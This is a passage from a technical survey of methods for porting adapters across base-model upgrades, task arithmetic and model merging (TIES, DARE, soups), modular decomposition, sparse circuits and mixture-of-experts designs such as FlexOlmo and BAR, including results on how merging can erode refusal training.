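| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

The old difference made the new base follow instructions, but it carried over few of the newer version's gains in competition maths and slightly lowered general knowledge.

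How well a fine-tuning change transfers depends heavily on how close the two base models are. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on the same maths data, and added the resulting weight differences to the other checkpoints. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on school maths. Adding the difference from the checkpoint just before it raised this to 77.1%, better than the 75.5% from fine-tuning it directly. Adding the difference from the earliest checkpoint cut it to 19.6%. Transfer worked best between checkpoints that were linearly connected, meaning roughly that a blend of their weights in any proportion still performs well.

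In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) adjust the old adapter before reusing it. They combine it with a compressed version of the change in the base model's weights and search for the best multiplier for each. Tuning the multipliers raised accuracy on a news-classification task to 77.2%, from 35.6% with both set to 1. They then start a shorter round of training from this combination, and report that adapters are ready up to 8.9 times sooner than with the alternatives. The search needs test examples for each task, so the method is closer to faster retraining than to reusing a finished adapter.

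When the new base has different layers, it may have no corresponding matrix to add the adapter to. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) aligns the two base models' internal representations before moving the weight difference, and *Cross-LoRA* (2025) projects adapters between model families such as Qwen and LLaMA without any training data. When Chen and colleagues implemented a different mapping method for an upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, the converted adapters scored 8.9%, while the new base scored 26.3% without an adapter.

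Chen and colleagues' own system, Heirloom, discards the old weights and transfers the behaviour. Before the upgrade, the old model with its adapter assigns a probability to each of 15 tags for film descriptions stored on the phone. The phone then unloads that model and trains a new adapter on the new base, minimising the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities, without needing the user's original tags. Over three upgrades, average accuracy changed by +1.9, +0.6 and −0.3 points. For the larger Qwen upgrade, the transfer took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery.

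Although the averages stayed stable, between 13% and 15% of previously correct answers became wrong in each upgrade. The averages don't show these negative flips because other answers improved. In the same-architecture case, starting Heirloom's training from the copied adapter made the result 5.1 points worse.

### Compiling an adapter from a description

Developers could avoid porting adapters if they could rebuild them from source, as programmers recompile a program for a new machine. One approach is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn et al., 2025) learns to reconstruct existing task adapters from written descriptions of the tasks.

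*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea to produce small functions that are hard to write as explicit rules, such as deciding whether an email is urgent. A language model with four billion weights first rewrites the developer's description more clearly and adds a few examples. A second model of the same size reads both versions, and a small network converts its activations into a list of multipliers. Each adapter matrix is a sum of 64 shared matrices, each scaled by one of the multipliers. The resulting adapter is about 23 MB after compression and runs on a frozen model with 0.6 billion weights, called the interpreter. Zhang and colleagues trained the second model and the small network together on ten million examples, so a new function needs no training of its own and compiles in about 2.3 seconds.

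On descriptions that were not in the training data, the compiled functions gave exactly the right output 73.8% of the time. The same small model scored 9.8% when given the description as an ordinary prompt, and Qwen3-32B, which is about fifty times larger, scored 68.7%. The test covered only cases where two stronger models agreed on the answer. On 1,618 descriptions from actual users, the compiled functions scored 50.7% and Qwen3-32B scored 51.9%.

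A ProgramAsWeights adapter is closer to ordinary source code than other adapters are. Its description is readable text, so Git can show a useful diff. According to ProgramAsWeights' *How It Works*, the same description and compiler version always produce the same program identifier. Each function loads its own adapter, so changing one function doesn't change the others.

Within a function there is no such guarantee, because editing one sentence of its description regenerates the whole adapter. Zhang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, but we can't tell from an average how many individual answers changed. The adapter also still depends on its base model, so moving to another interpreter requires a compiler trained for that interpreter. A newer base model can perform worse. Functions compiled for Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 67.3%, 6.5 points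 lower than functions compiled for the older, slightly smaller model.

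## Can separately trained changes be added, subtracted and merged?

When Lin and colleagues added Llama 3.0's instruction-tuning difference to the Llama 3.1 base, they used a weight difference as a patch for a model it wasn't made from. Task arithmetic goes further and applies several such patches to one model. If θ stands for all of a model's weights in a fixed order, the task vector for one task is

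τ = θ_tuned − θ_base.

Adding the vectors from several tasks to the base model gives θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …), where the user chooses the multiplier λ by trying several values on held-out examples. Subtracting a vector from the base model gives θ_base − λτ, which moves the weights from their starting point in the direction opposite to training. The aim is to make the model worse at the task than the base model was. Undoing a change is a different operation, θ_tuned − τ, which returns the base model (up to rounding).

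### The first experiments

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced these operations in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and tested them on image classifiers and language models. The image classifiers were versions of CLIP, which matches pictures to written labels and can therefore take on a new classification task without extra weights. They fine-tuned each version separately on each of eight tasks, including classifying car models, traffic signs and satellite photographs.

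Before fine-tuning, the largest CLIP model averaged 64.8% on the eight tasks. Subtracting a task's vector cut accuracy on that task to 19.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but left average accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%. The drop on ImageNet may therefore be due to the size of the change rather than its direction.

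"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. This reduced the original model's rate of toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on toxic comments, also stopped the toxic output, but it raised perplexity above ten billion, which means the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

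Addition worked well on the image tasks. Adding any two of the eight vectors gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. With all eight vectors, the best model kept 91.2%. The gains on language tasks were small. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible public checkpoints for the model T5-base and tried adding each one's vector to a model already fine-tuned for the target task. Adding the best of the 427 raised the average over four tasks only from 78.1% to 78.6%.

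They also tried analogies. Suppose someone has labelled Amazon reviews (positive or negative) but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. The missing vector for Yelp sentiment might be roughly

τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text),

where the last two vectors come from training the model to predict the words of the reviews. For the smallest T5 model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, and training on labelled Yelp reviews reached 91.1%. The largest model already scored 95.0% without the analogy and 95.1% with it.

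### When addition works

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, wrote down exactly what addition has to achieve. Suppose that each task has its own set of inputs and that no input belongs to two tasks. On an input x from task i, a model with every vector added should give the same output as a model with only that task's vector:

f(x; θ_base + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_base + α_iτ_i).

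Here f(x; θ) is the output of a network with weights θ, and each α is a multiplier. On an input from none of the tasks, the output should match the base model's. They named this property weight disentanglement. It amounts to requiring that every vector be local. It doesn't guarantee precision, since a disentangled model can still be bad at all its tasks.

One can measure the property for a pair of tasks by counting how often the model with both vectors and the model with only the relevant one make different predictions. In a small CLIP model, the predictions rarely differed when the multipliers were small, but differed much more often once both exceeded 1. This helps explain why the best λ is usually below 1.

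An earlier explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network responds almost linearly, so the effects of two changes add up. But even in a linear network, a change made for one task can affect another. The two-weight unit from earlier is exactly linear, yet raising its output on input A by 1 also raised its output on input B by 0.88. The matching change for B affects A by the same amount, so adding the two changes raises both outputs by 1.88. Multiplying the sum by 0.53 brings both increases back to 1. If the second task instead needs the output on B to fall by 1, the sum raises the output on A by only 0.12, and the multiplier would have to be about 8.5.

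Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also showed that CLIP did not behave linearly. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the base weights and added the same eight task vectors. The approximation scored 57.1% and the real network 71.4%, so the non-linear part of the network contributed a good deal. However, the approximation was better disentangled. Fine-tuning the linear version from the start raised the addition score to 76.5%. It also improved subtraction, cutting accuracy on the target task to 10.9% instead of 24.0% with almost the same ImageNet score. Networks with random weights showed no disentanglement, so pre-training must produce it.

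*On Task Vectors and Gradients*, a 2025 theory paper, analyses how task vectors arise under plain gradient descent in which each step uses the whole dataset. After one step, the vector for task t is −η∇L_t, where η is the learning rate and ∇L_t is the gradient of the error on that task. Adding the vectors for two tasks gives −η∇(L₁ + L₂), the same step that joint training on both datasets would take. Over more steps, the results of addition and joint training differ by an amount proportional to η². Joint training recalculates both gradients at each new set of weights, so it can correct interference between the tasks as it appears, whereas addition combines two changes that were computed separately.

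The theory fits experimental results. The paper reports that models fine-tuned for one pass over their data can merge as well as fully fine-tuned ones, or better. Ilharco and colleagues had already found that low learning rates produced vectors that combined better, and that a few hundred training steps were enough.

Other researchers have tried to produce cleaner vectors during fine-tuning. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes updating only selected weights. In its baseline results, ordinary addition of vectors kept between 77% and 91% of the specialised models' accuracy across six CLIP and T5 models. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) investigates which properties of the base model favour disentanglement and how to build it into the vectors.

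### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including unwanted changes. *Personality Vector* (2025) fine-tuned language models to show traits such as extraversion and then subtracted the resulting vectors. The trait scores moved in the opposite direction, as intended, but the models also began to answer personality questions with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. The vectors for different traits had a lot in common, including ordinary conversational habits, so subtracting any of them also made the models somewhat worse at conversation.

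Contrastive weight steering tries to cancel this shared part. Instead of comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, one trains two copies of the base on the same prompts to behave in opposite ways, and subtracts one copy from the other:

θ_new = θ_base + α(θ₊ − θ₋).

Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's should largely remove whatever both copies learned, such as the topic or the format of the answers. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) uses such differences to control writing style, multiplying them by a number that sets how strong the style is.

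In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested the method on refusals. They trained one copy to begin its answers to harmful prompts with a refusal and the other to begin by complying. Adding the difference to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its refusal rate from 42.2% to 86.0% on crime-related prompts and from 1.2% to 15.4% on harmless ones. They then limited training to less than 5% of the weights, chosen for their measured effect on refusal. This version refused 83.6% of the harmful prompts and 2.6% of the harmless ones, and its score on school maths fell by about one point.

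The improvement was much smaller on some other models. On Gemma-3-4B, the unrestricted method refused 3.0% of harmless prompts in the crime test and the restricted method refused 2.8%. Kasliwal and colleagues also say they chose the multiplier for their own method under a cap on harmless refusals, which may account for part of its advantage. Prompts seeking medical advice were harder for both methods. After the restricted edit, Gemma-3-12B refused only 14.2% of the medical prompts it should have refused.

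Developers can instead steer the activations by adding a fixed vector to them during every forward pass. This leaves the checkpoint unchanged, but with the same Llama model and crime prompts, the steered model refused 25.0% of harmless prompts. Steering vectors for different behaviours are also hard to combine. *First-Order Steering* (2026) therefore merges weight differences first, then approximates the result as a steering vector, with a mathematical bound on the error.

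### Why the models need a common starting point

Merging usually means averaging whole models or their task vectors, which produces a set of weights that neither model had during training. The test of whether merging will work is to measure the loss, the error that training minimises, along the straight line between the two models in weight space. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define the loss barrier as the highest loss on that line minus the loss of the worse model. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero.

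Models fine-tuned from the same base usually pass this test, and models trained separately from random weights usually fail it. One reason is that the order of hidden units is arbitrary. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden units can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has −1 and −1. Swapping the two units gives a network that computes the same function, but averaging the original with the swapped copy makes every weight zero, so the merged network returns 0 for every input.

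Ainsworth and colleagues' *Git Re-Basin* fixes this by reordering one model's units to match the other's before averaging. Matching the units in a layer is an assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs, and standard algorithms can solve it. Ainsworth and colleagues used this method to merge two independently trained image classifiers with no loss barrier on the small CIFAR-10 benchmark. They conjectured that almost all trained networks would be connected without a barrier once aligned, but also found a counterexample.

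Merging more than two separately trained models is harder. *Git Re-Basin* aligns each model in turn to the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad model before alignment. It proposes merging the models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, which takes more computation. Developers of language models nearly always avoid the problem by merging only models that have the same base.

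Even then, distance matters. Song and Zheng give a bound for the average of two models:

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × (distance between the models)².

The constant L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Halving the distance divides the worst possible damage by four, which is another reason short fine-tuning runs merge well. The bound only limits how bad the result can be on the data the loss covers, and nobody knows L for a large language model.

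### Averaging, TIES and DARE

Plain averaging began as a way to combine several attempts at the same task. Normally, someone fine-tunes a model many times with different settings and keeps the best one. A uniform "model soup" instead averages all of them. A greedy soup starts with one model and adds each of the others to the average only if doing so improves the score on held-out data. Song and Zheng report that greedy soups did better than both uniform soups and the best single model on ImageNet and altered versions of it. The greedy rule is the closest in this family of methods to a test that can reject a proposed change.

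When the models have learned different tasks, their changes can pull the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only three weights, and fine-tuning on two tasks gives

τ₁ = (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and τ₂ = (−0.4, −0.3, 0.02).

| Method | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (λ = 1) | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.015 |
| TIES | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

Averaging almost cancels the change to the first weight, although both tasks changed it more than any other. *TIES-Merging* (2023) was an attempt to prevent this. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, describe its steps:

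1. Trim each vector by setting its smallest entries to zero. If each vector here keeps its two largest entries, the third entry of both becomes zero.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the trimmed vectors. The first weight gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so its sign is positive. The second gives −0.5, so its sign is negative.
3. Average only the entries that have the elected sign. For the first weight that leaves 0.5 alone, and for the second it is the average of −0.2 and −0.3.

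The user then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base model. TIES has preserved the first task's large change in full, but training on the second task lowered the first weight by 0.4, and the merged model raises it by 0.5. That is twice as far from the second task's value as the average would have been. TIES relies on the assumption that a few large losses do less harm than many partial cancellations. Whether that is true depends on what each weight does, which the method doesn't take into account.

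DARE reduces overlap between task vectors by randomly setting each entry to zero with probability p. It divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, so each entry's expected value stays the same. With p = 0.5, τ₁ might become (1.0, 0, 0.02). *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), which introduced DARE, removed 90% of the entries and found that the model's internal representations of each token still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals (1 would mean the same direction). Skipping the division usually gave worse results. With 90% of entries removed, two models both keep their change to a given weight only 1% of the time, so few direct clashes remain. Users often apply TIES to the resulting vectors.

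### How much merging helps current language models

The early tests used small models and clearly separate tasks. In a larger set of experiments, Yadav and colleagues merged up to eight fine-tuned versions of Google's PaLM-2, in sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion weights. Merging worked better with larger models and with models fine-tuned from a base that had already learned to follow instructions. On tasks that none of the merged models had trained on, merges of eight large models often did better than one model trained on all eight kinds of task. At the largest size, averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE performed about equally well.

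Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, found the same convergence in 10,866 merges of Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned nine versions of each base on different areas of maths, science and programming. As they merged more of these versions, the average loss over all nine areas followed a simple curve:

loss = floor + A / (k + b),

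where k is the number of merged models and the floor, A and b are constants fitted to the data. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six models, and larger base models had a lower floor. Their explanation is statistical. Each task vector is a shared useful direction plus some variation of its own, and averaging k of them divides the variance by k. The formula predicts the average over many possible merges, so a particular pair of models can still turn out badly.

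One team trained those models, using identical settings and matching data. Raffel's vision of community-built models requires merging models that different people trained independently, and the results of doing so are weaker. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) took twelve public fine-tuned checkpoints for each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, merged random subsets with six methods, and tested the merged models on sixteen standard benchmarks.

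| Method | Average change from the base model, 12 checkpoints merged |
|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | +1.02 |
| Model Stock | +0.13 |
| TIES | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −5.36 |

Model Stock moves the base model part of the way towards the average of the checkpoints. TSV-Merge and Iso-C break each weight difference into directions, then rescale or separate those directions. These two methods moved the weights much further from the base than the others did. Subspace Boosting added little to plain task arithmetic.

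Only task arithmetic improved reliably with more checkpoints. With two checkpoints it beat the base model about half the time, and with six or more it did so every time. The gain was small, about one point, but the typical checkpoint was 1.1 points worse than its base, so merging recovered something useful from models that had mostly got worse. Hitit and colleagues think task arithmetic succeeded because it effectively averaged the vectors and stayed close to the base. They also report that merges beat the best single checkpoint for three of the four base models, but this comparison is harder to interpret because it lists 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B checkpoints as better than the best one. Llama 3.1 8B had an unusually strong checkpoint, which merges of four or more checkpoints never beat.

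Merging has nevertheless become a normal step in building some commercial models. Yadav and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 as models whose developers combined checkpoints from different data versions, training settings or stages. Hitit and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Cohere among work in which merged models kept much of the performance of the specialised models they combined, but did not exceed it. In such cases, one company controls the base model, the data and the tests, which makes merging much easier than under the conditions Raffel had in mind.

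### A merge with no conflict warning

If two programmers change the same line of a file, Git stops the merge until someone chooses what to keep. Merging weights, however, produces a complete model whenever the arrays have the same shapes, and the resulting file doesn't show whether both changes survived.

The angle between two task vectors seems a more promising basis for a merge warning than differences in sign. Two unrelated vectors have opposite signs in about half their entries, so if TIES printed a warning for each one, every merge would produce millions of warnings, most of them meaningless. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal and suggested that this was why they could be added with little interference.

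Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found a case where this check fails. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The two task vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.011, where 0 means exactly orthogonal.

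| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged by DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All the merged models kept most of their ability to refuse but lost the ability to grade, getting fewer grades right than the 25% expected from random guessing. The merge would have looked successful if the models had been tested only for jailbreaks.

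Choudhary and colleagues attribute this mainly to size. The refusal model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its task vector was four to five times as large in every layer. Where the two vectors had opposite signs, TIES kept the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained a second refusal model on the same number of examples as the grading model. The merges still failed, so size is only part of the explanation. Averaging reached 10.5% on grading. Combining DARE and TIES reached 20.0%, but refusals of jailbreaks fell to 29.2%.

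Another part of the explanation may be that weight disentanglement, by definition, assumes each task has its own inputs, whereas both models here had learned to respond to harmful prompts, in incompatible ways. No merged model can reply to the same prompt with both a grade and a refusal. A similar problem occurs in code when two people edit different files and Git merges them without reporting a conflict, but the program breaks because one edit relied on something the other removed. Programmers catch such errors by running tests, and a merged model likewise needs tests for every ability that matters. Inspecting the model's internals may not be enough, because *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) found only weak correlations between how merged models behaved and what their internal representations contained.

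Merging is especially likely to damage safety training unnoticed, because people who merge models for other reasons may not test for safety. Choudhary and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and others, which found that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones could make the result less safe. A merge can also weaken safety when none of the models is misaligned. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen with their own base models, in varying proportions. Scores on a test of toxic output got worse as the share of the base model grew, until they settled near the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that this adds no new risk, since anyone can already download the base model. That is reasonable for deliberate misuse, but a company that merges its chatbot to improve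 something else may still get more toxic output than it expects.

Someone with example inputs might be able to tell before merging whether a merge is likely to fail. In *Model Merging by Output Space Projection*, a 2026 summary of work at Oxford, Evans treats the choice of multipliers as an optimisation problem. The method calculates the correction that the base model's output needs on each example, then the share of the total correction that a given way of merging can supply. If the share is low, the merge is likely to fail. In tests on image classifiers and language models, merges that could supply more of the correction had lower errors. The check covers only the examples used, so it would have caught the lost grading ability only if they had included grading prompts.

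Whether one contribution to a merge can be subtracted afterward depends on the method. If the task vectors were simply added, subtracting one leaves the others in place, apart from rounding. TIES uses all the vectors to choose the sign of each merged parameter, so removing one can change how the others combine. The only dependable way to remove a contribution is to keep the base model and all the original task vectors, and rerun the merge without it.

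## Can a network be built from parts that are replaced or upgraded separately?

Merging mixes everyone's changes into one set of weights. A modular network would keep those changes in separate parts, so that an engineer could replace the part that recognises a handwritten 5, or the part that writes code, without changing the rest. Some researchers look for such parts in networks that weren't trained to have them, while others build the separation in from the start.

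### Cutting a trained classifier into modules

*On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2020) splits image classifiers into one module per class. A network that classifies ten digits becomes ten networks, each of which takes the same image and outputs whether it shows one particular digit.

To build the module for 0, they ran training images of zeros through the network and deleted the connections of hidden units that were inactive. The remaining network labeled every image 0 because it had lost the connections that led to other answers, so they restored the strongest connections for the other digits and combined the other nine outputs into a single "not 0". To classify an image, the software runs all ten modules and picks the digit whose module gives a positive answer. If several modules or none give a positive answer, it picks the digit whose module is most confident.

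The method was tested on 16 small networks, with one to four hidden layers of 49 units, trained on pictures of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothes. Reassembling the networks from their modules lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points on average. But the modules still shared much of their content. On an overlap index from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average for modules of the same network ranged from 0.40 to 0.75. Another version of the method cut the overlap to 0.14 or less in 14 of the 16 networks, but none of those 14 then had an accuracy above 24%. The other two networks still worked, and their modules still overlapped by about half.

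Replacement worked when the old part was clearly faulty. Pan and Rajan trained a network on only 500 images of the digit 5 and 6,000 of each other digit, then replaced its module for 5 with one from a properly trained network. Accuracy rose from 96.82% to 98.66%. In 40 ordinary swaps, which moved modules from networks with four hidden layers into networks with one, accuracy rose in ten but fell by 0.76 points on average.

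Modules from networks trained on different data combined less well. A module for the digit 1 and a module for the letter I told the two characters apart 57.0% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while a network trained on both scored 96.3%. Neither module had been trained on the other character, and a classifier's module depends partly on what it has to reject, unlike a function in a program, which does its job whatever other functions the program contains.

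The same group extended the method to other kinds of network. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same weights at every position in an image, so deleting a weight for one unit deletes it for all of them. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) avoids this by recording which positions to switch off, which lowered accuracy by 1.77 points. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) covers networks that process sequences. Decomposition reduced accuracy by 0.6% and replacing modules reduced it by 7.16%, although translation quality stayed about the same when the researchers replaced the modules for whole languages.

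*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) attributes the overlap to ordinary training, which leaves many units active for several classes. Its method, MODA, adds three training penalties that encourage similar activations for images of the same class, dissimilar activations for different classes, and few active units. The resulting modules were as small as 2.1% of the original network and overlapped by as little as 1.4%, with no loss of accuracy. Replacing weak modules with ones from stronger networks raised accuracy on the target class by 12 points on average. It also raised accuracy on the other classes by 3.5 points, so the effect of the swap was not confined to the target class.

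All this work divides the network using a fixed list of classes. A language model has no such list, so researchers must identify its parts before they can divide it.

### Looking for separable circuits

A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight in an ordinary network can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. One response is to train networks with few nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

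They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the first unit's signal to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

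When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside a circuit at its average activation, performance on the task stayed intact, but removing only the circuit badly damaged it. They also used a circuit that counts nested brackets to predict a failure. The circuit averages over all the text so far, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal, and the model did close long lists incorrectly.

Even these circuits are not isolated. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them, so replacing one of those components could affect whatever the other 32 connections do. Gao and colleagues also call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, do not expect them to match the best models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

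Parameter decomposition starts instead from an ordinary trained model and tries to write its weights as a sum of simple parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into matrices of rank one:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ.

Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds to one direction in its output. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for overlapping features. A second network, trained alongside the parts, estimates which ones matter for each token. If its estimates are right, removing any combination of the parts it marks as unimportant should leave the output unchanged.

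Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made that requirement stricter by searching for the combinations whose removal does the most damage. They decomposed a whole language model of 67 million weights into about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions like "and" and "but". Parts in the attention layers usually spread over several attention heads, so the divisions learned in training did not match those built into the architecture.

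With all its parts switched on, the decomposed model predicted text almost as well as the original. With only the parts rated important for each token, it did no better than the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Removing the parts rated unimportant was not reliably safe. A short search for harmful combinations found one that moved the output by a KL divergence of 0.83, and a search 16 times longer found one that moved it by 40.2, leaving the output with little relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing a single part by hand, but they present this as a proof of concept and leave avoiding side effects to later work.

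### Experts and routers

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers that process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. If x is the token's list of activations, the layer computes

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and pᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The router is usually a single matrix with one row per expert, and it scores each expert by multiplying that row by x. Developers adopted the design to save computation, since a model can have many experts and run only a few of them at a time.

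Ordinary training does not give a mixture-of-experts model one expert for chemistry and another for French. The router chooses experts separately for each token, and nothing in the training objective favours using the same experts throughout a document. Developers also add a penalty that pushes the router to use all experts equally. When they calculate this penalty over only a few documents, it spreads each document's tokens across many experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the experts that processed them in a standard model and found groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A paragraph on any subject contains all of these, so it needs most of the experts.

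### FlexOlmo: experts trained apart

Training each expert on its own data is one way to make experts match subjects. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, used this approach to let organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their documents. They began with a public model of seven billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Seven further datasets, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, stood in for private collections.

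Each data owner builds a small mixture-of-experts model with two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward layers. The owner freezes one copy and the attention layers, and trains only the other copy on their own data. Every new expert therefore learns to work with the same frozen expert. In a test with four experts, training them without this arrangement lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

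The owner also trains one row of the router. It starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so it already points towards similar text. The full model places the experts side by side and stacks their rows into a single router. Each new row was trained only against the public expert's row, so Shi and colleagues subtract a constant from each new expert's score to keep the router from choosing that expert too readily. They can also tune the router afterwards on public text that resembles the private data.

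The combined model averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Even without the final tuning, it scored 51.3. The gain over the public model was largest in mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5.

Removing a dataset means deleting its expert and that expert's row of the router. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. This rollback is more selective than most methods offer and needs no retraining. However, deleting the weights trained on the news data is different from removing the ability to write news. The public model had never trained on that dataset and still scored 76.0 on news writing, against 80.7 for the full model. The design also doesn't guarantee that removing an expert will leave unrelated tasks unaffected. The model uses four of its eight experts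 for each token, so the news expert probably contributes to plenty of text that isn't news.

### BAR: upgrading one expert at a time

FlexOlmo trained its experts on raw text with the shared layers frozen. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that this method failed in the later training stages that turn a language model into a useful assistant. A tool-use expert, which has to handle new special tokens, scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen, close to the 19.6 of a model with no tool-use training. It scored 46.4 once they unfroze the embedding and output layers. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress until they unfroze the attention layers as well.

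Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), therefore unfreezes more of the model at each training stage. It keeps the shared layers frozen while an expert trains on a large body of text about its subject, unfreezes the token layers for supervised fine-tuning, and unfreezes all the shared layers for reinforcement learning. Each expert ends up with its own version of the shared layers. BAR averages these versions, then trains a new router on 5% of the fine-tuning data while all other weights stay frozen.

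Morrison and colleagues added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a general assistant with seven billion weights, keeping its original feed-forward layers as a fifth expert. They then tested two upgrades. In one, they replaced a code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. In the other, they added reinforcement learning to a mathematics expert previously trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the change in the combined model's score.

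| Area tested | New code expert | Improved mathematics expert |
|---|---|---|
| Code | +16.5 | +0.3 |
| Mathematics | −0.4 | +13.0 |
| Tool use | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Safety | −0.3 | +1.1 |
| Knowledge | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Reasoning | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Chat | +1.9 | +0.7 |

Few other methods for changing a language model show gains this large with side effects this small. But both are measured as averages over whole benchmarks, which can hide negative flips, and Morrison and colleagues do not report how many individual answers changed.

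The combined model averaged 49.1, compared with 45.3 for training one model on the new subjects in sequence and 47.8 for retraining it on all of them together. Retraining from an earlier checkpoint, with the large subject-specific texts included, scored higher, at 50.5, but requires access to that checkpoint and all the data.

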